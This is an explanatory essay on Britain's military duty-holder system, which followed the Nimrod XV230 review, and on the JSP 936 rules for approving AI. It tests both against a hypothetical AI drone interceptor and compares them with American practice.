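Before a dangerous activity starts, Britain's armed forces try to settle who will answer for it. They appoint a duty holder, a named person who is personally accountable for the risk to life and can stop the activity. The duty holder belongs to the force that uses the equipment, whereas most American officials who accept safety risks belong to the organisations that buy it.

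### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, investigated for the government and made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

The Nimrod had a safety case, an assurance case arguing that a system is safe in a stated use. BAE Systems drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's project team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called the result "lamentable". The people involved assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe, and BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that Haddon-Cave wanted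 future cases to be succinct, home-grown and light on documents.

Haddon-Cave also found that reorganisations had blurred responsibility for airworthiness by spreading it across many offices. In December 2009 the government announced a military aviation authority and changes to how the ministry managed airworthiness (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). Duty holders were introduced after the review, first in aviation and later for dangerous activities across the armed forces.

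### Who becomes a duty holder

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5*, last revised on 1 September 2026, sets out four levels. The right-hand column shows who might fill each post if the British Army bought the interceptor.

| Level | Who normally holds it | For the interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | The leader of one of the ministry's four main areas | The Chief of the Defence Staff |
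| Senior | The head of a service | The Chief of the General Staff, who heads the Army |
| Operating | A senior officer who oversees the activity | A major general |
| Delivery | The officer who supervises it day to day | The commander of the air-defence units |

The executive level is a recent addition. *S&EP Leaflet 09 2015* (2024), from the ministry's buying organisation, Defence Equipment and Support, described only three levels.

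Duty holders appoint those below them by letter, and each appointee must formally accept the appointment. The senior duty holder decides how much risk the others may hold. Everyone in the chain needs direct access to the duty holder above and should take a course within three months of appointment. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* sets stricter rules for aviation, requiring the regulator to endorse the operating and delivery duty holders, who need experience of supervising flying. These duty holders' ordinary commanders may not direct or try to influence their safety decisions.

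The system covers only activities that present a "credible and reasonably foreseeable" risk to life and for which the ordinary safety arrangements are inadequate. The senior duty holder normally decides which activities need it, unless a regulation already requires it. A footnote to the rules defines risk to life as a "high probability" of a death. Read literally, this definition could exclude a classifier that mistakes one helicopter in 1,000 for a drone. The ministry should make clear that a risk counts if an accident would probably kill someone, even if accidents are rare.

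### As low as reasonably practicable

A duty holder must reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. British safety law has applied a test of this kind to employers since 1974. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) says a risk is this low when the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The person in control of the activity has to show this. American programs reduce a risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, without weighting the comparison in favor of safety.

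Suppose the interceptor guards the base described earlier, where fielding it early leads to 72*p* expected deaths if the classifier's error rate is *p*. A second identification receiver, costing £8 million, would halve that number. Suppose also that officials value preventing a death at £2 million and consider a cost grossly disproportionate once it exceeds three times the benefit. (Both figures are invented.)

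| Clean passes | Highest error rate the tests allow | Deaths the receiver could prevent | Most the duty holder should spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 1.8 | About £10.6 million |
| 107 | 2.8% | 1.0 | About £6 million |

After 60 passes without an error, the duty holder cannot show that the receiver is too expensive. Another 47 error-free passes, which would take about four hours of flying, would be enough to show it. A duty holder who refused to pay for either the receiver or the flights would have a very weak case. The British test therefore gives a reason to ask for missing evidence, but only to someone who understands how little 60 passes prove.

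A risk can still be high after every reasonable precaution, so the duty holder must also decide whether it is tolerable, meaning worth taking for the military benefit. The ministry's guidance allows an otherwise unacceptable risk only in exceptional circumstances, such as actual or imminent combat or the need to save a life.

### Stopping the activity or referring it upward

If the delivery duty holder can't make the risk both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, they must refer it up the chain. A senior duty holder who can't reduce the risk that far has a legal responsibility to stop the activity. A risk that nobody can reduce far enough must go to the Secretary of State for Defence. Meanwhile, the activity should stop unless a minister has already endorsed an overwhelming operational need for it. In an emergency, the senior duty holder may go straight to the Secretary of State.

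When senior officials overrule a duty holder's safety objection to a budget cut, the aviation rules also require a named person of at least two-star rank to take responsibility for the decision. The objection stays on record while it remains unresolved, and the duty holder still doesn't have to accept the risk. The American rules described earlier do not create a similar record of who cut the money for a fix.

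### Operators, buyers and certifiers

The duty holder is responsible for operating the equipment safely, while buyers and engineers must supply equipment that the force can operate safely. DE&S's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* tells buyers to define how a system must behave, but lets only the duty holder decide how much risk is tolerable. According to DE&S (2024), named officials in the buying organisation sign safety cases, safety certificates and release-to-service documents under letters of their own.

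For an aircraft, the senior responsible owner, who runs the program, owns the safety case until the operating duty holder takes it over. A type airworthiness authority is responsible for the design. The Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety and investigates accidents, is independent of all three. If the interceptor's supplier or buyers found that the classifier failed an agreed safety criterion, they would have to tell the duty holder and agree a plan to deal with it.

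It has been hard to decide how far duty holders' accountability should extend. In its *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015), the Military Aviation Authority narrowed their accountability for airworthiness and maintenance because they had "no authority over the standards". The current rules again make duty holders accountable for maintenance and continuing airworthiness, but limit them to oversight where an accredited organisation does the maintenance. AI raises the same difficulty, because a major general can forbid the interceptor's use in snow but cannot retrain the classifier.

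### JSP 936 and approval of military AI

The Ministry of Defence assigns responsibility for AI in a separate directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Officials rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of its ethical risks, which include physical harm, bias and unreliable behaviour. The rating determines who approves that use.

| Rating | Who approves |
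|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that holds the budget, which may delegate the decision |

An AI weapon therefore does not need a minister's approval, even if it is rated critical. AI that uses physical force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. If any of these is risky enough to need top-level approval, the ministry's AI policy unit must see it.

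Officials rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard were "in place and working as intended". As with the American risk table, the Army may be tempted to assume that a soldier will catch most of the classifier's mistakes. That assumption might lower the rating from severe to moderate, and the Army could then approve the interceptor on its own authority.

Each large defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its projects have proper ethical and technical checks. When an AI system moves from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. JSP 936 also covers language models, except for common office tools whose output carries little risk. If a British headquarters used a model to summarise patrol reports, someone would have to accept the risk that it left something out. The American rules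 leave unclear who would do so. But one officer for the whole Army could not study every tool, so most of the work would fall to delegates.

JSP 936 also states that neither the operator nor the duty holder is solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour. Organisations must name the people responsible for other factors, such as the correctness of the training data. If a system causes severe harm or behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must halt it or take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

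The public text dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised to review it at least every two years. The text still assigns duties to "top-level budget" organisations, while the safety rules of September 2026 divide the ministry into four areas, so officials have to work out how the two fit together.

The ministry called the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. UK Defence Journal reported that each major defence organisation had appointed its senior officer by the time of a 2025 progress report. The toolkit for rating ethical risks is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for AI project teams, so outsiders cannot check why one weapon's risk is rated severe and another's moderate. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of putting the directive into effect.

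### The interceptor in the British system

British regulators would first have to decide whether the interceptor counts as an aircraft or a munition, which affects the detailed rules. Either way, the supplier and the buying team would have to provide evidence that it is safe to use. The Army would rate the interceptor's AI under JSP 936 and get approval at the level that matches the rating. The operating duty holder would then set an operating envelope, the limits within which units may use the interceptor. The envelope might require a soldier to approve every launch and forbid use in snow or near an airport.

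If the contractor retrained the classifier, JSP 936 would require tests of both its old and new behaviour. The duty holder would have to decide whether the old operating limits were still safe, and could pause use while deciding.

| Question | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the danger to friendly aircraft? | An acquisition official, chosen by the grade of the risk | A duty holder in the force that uses the interceptor |
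| Who can refuse? | That official and, for serious or high risks, the users' representative | The duty holder, whatever the grade and at any time |
| What do officials record? | The risk grade and a signature for one configuration | Letters of appointment, the safety case and risks referred upward |
| Who decides in combat? | The combatant commander | The operational commander, who must report going outside the envelope |
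| Who is answerable? | The signatory's superiors may act, but need not | The duty holder answers up the chain to the Secretary of State, who answers to Parliament |

The main difference between the British and American systems is who can accept safety risks after fielding. American acquisition officials keep that authority even when units own the weapon, while in Britain it passes to an officer who can see how units use the weapon. That officer must also consider everyone the activity may affect, including helicopter crews, although the helicopter squadrons still don't sign off on the risk themselves.

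British courts are also more open than American ones to claims from a dead soldier's family. In 2013 the Supreme Court allowed claims against the Ministry of Defence over equipment and training in Iraq to proceed, including claims about a British tank that had fired on another. The Feres doctrine would normally bar a similar case in the United States. The British claimants still had to prove negligence, and they were suing the ministry, not the official who had made the decision.

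### Whether naming people improves decisions

The ministry believes the reforms worked, and DE&S credits the Nimrod review with "far-reaching improvements" in safety and governance. But the ministry is judging its own reforms. Britain also introduced duty holders alongside a new regulator and other changes, so it would be hard to separate their effects using accident counts. Even if the reforms had achieved nothing, a fleet that averaged one fatal crash every five years would have a 14 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

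A better argument for the British system is that it makes each new duty holder look at old risks before taking them on. An Osprey risk could stay open for a decade while managers changed. Under the British aviation rules, every transfer of responsibility for a safety case requires a full review of it, and a working group must examine the case at least once a year. The review could also become a paperwork exercise, but the new duty holder has a personal reason to read the safety case.

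That personal reason can also make a duty holder too cautious. If the interceptor hits a helicopter, the duty holder answers for it, but the aviation rules make the operational commander answer for deaths from hostile action. So if a duty holder keeps the interceptor out of a base under nightly attack and drones kill soldiers there, the commander answers for those deaths. This split protects safety decisions from pressure, but it would lead to bad decisions if the two officers did not talk.

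Lack of money is a more practical problem. A duty holder who can't afford the £8 million receiver may have only the power to stop. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) requires a leader who can't fund a necessary safety measure to refer the risk upward, and attempts to find the money locally must not delay this. But it also directs managers to try rearranging their own budgets first, so an official could spend months doing that before referring the risk. A fixed deadline for referral, perhaps 30 days, would help. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a similar warning to the panel that responsible AI "is not free" and needs money for skills and technical checks.

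Duty holders may find expertise harder to get than money. Aviation duty holders need years of flying experience, which helps them judge the risk from a tired crew or a worn engine but not from a classifier. The ministry had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role when it published JSP 936. The duty holder should have a statistician from outside the program who can explain what the tests did not settle.

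The last weakness arises in combat. Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex C* (2026), an operational commander may go outside the envelope only when military need and time pressure both require it. The commander must tell the duty holder or, if that is impossible, record the decision and report it as soon as possible. From then on, the commander owns the added risk. Under the aviation rules, 72 hours is the longest reasonable period for this in all but the most exceptional cases, after which the duty holder should widen the envelope or the activity should stop.

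This exception is sensible for the interceptor. If twenty drones approach at once, the commander, who is responsible for the soldiers under attack, can decide to let it fire without approval for each launch. In a long war, though, the commander might need that mode every night, and repeated 72-hour exceptions would become normal use without anyone reassessing the risk. The battery should send its logs to the duty holder after each exception to help the duty holder decide whether to widen the envelope.
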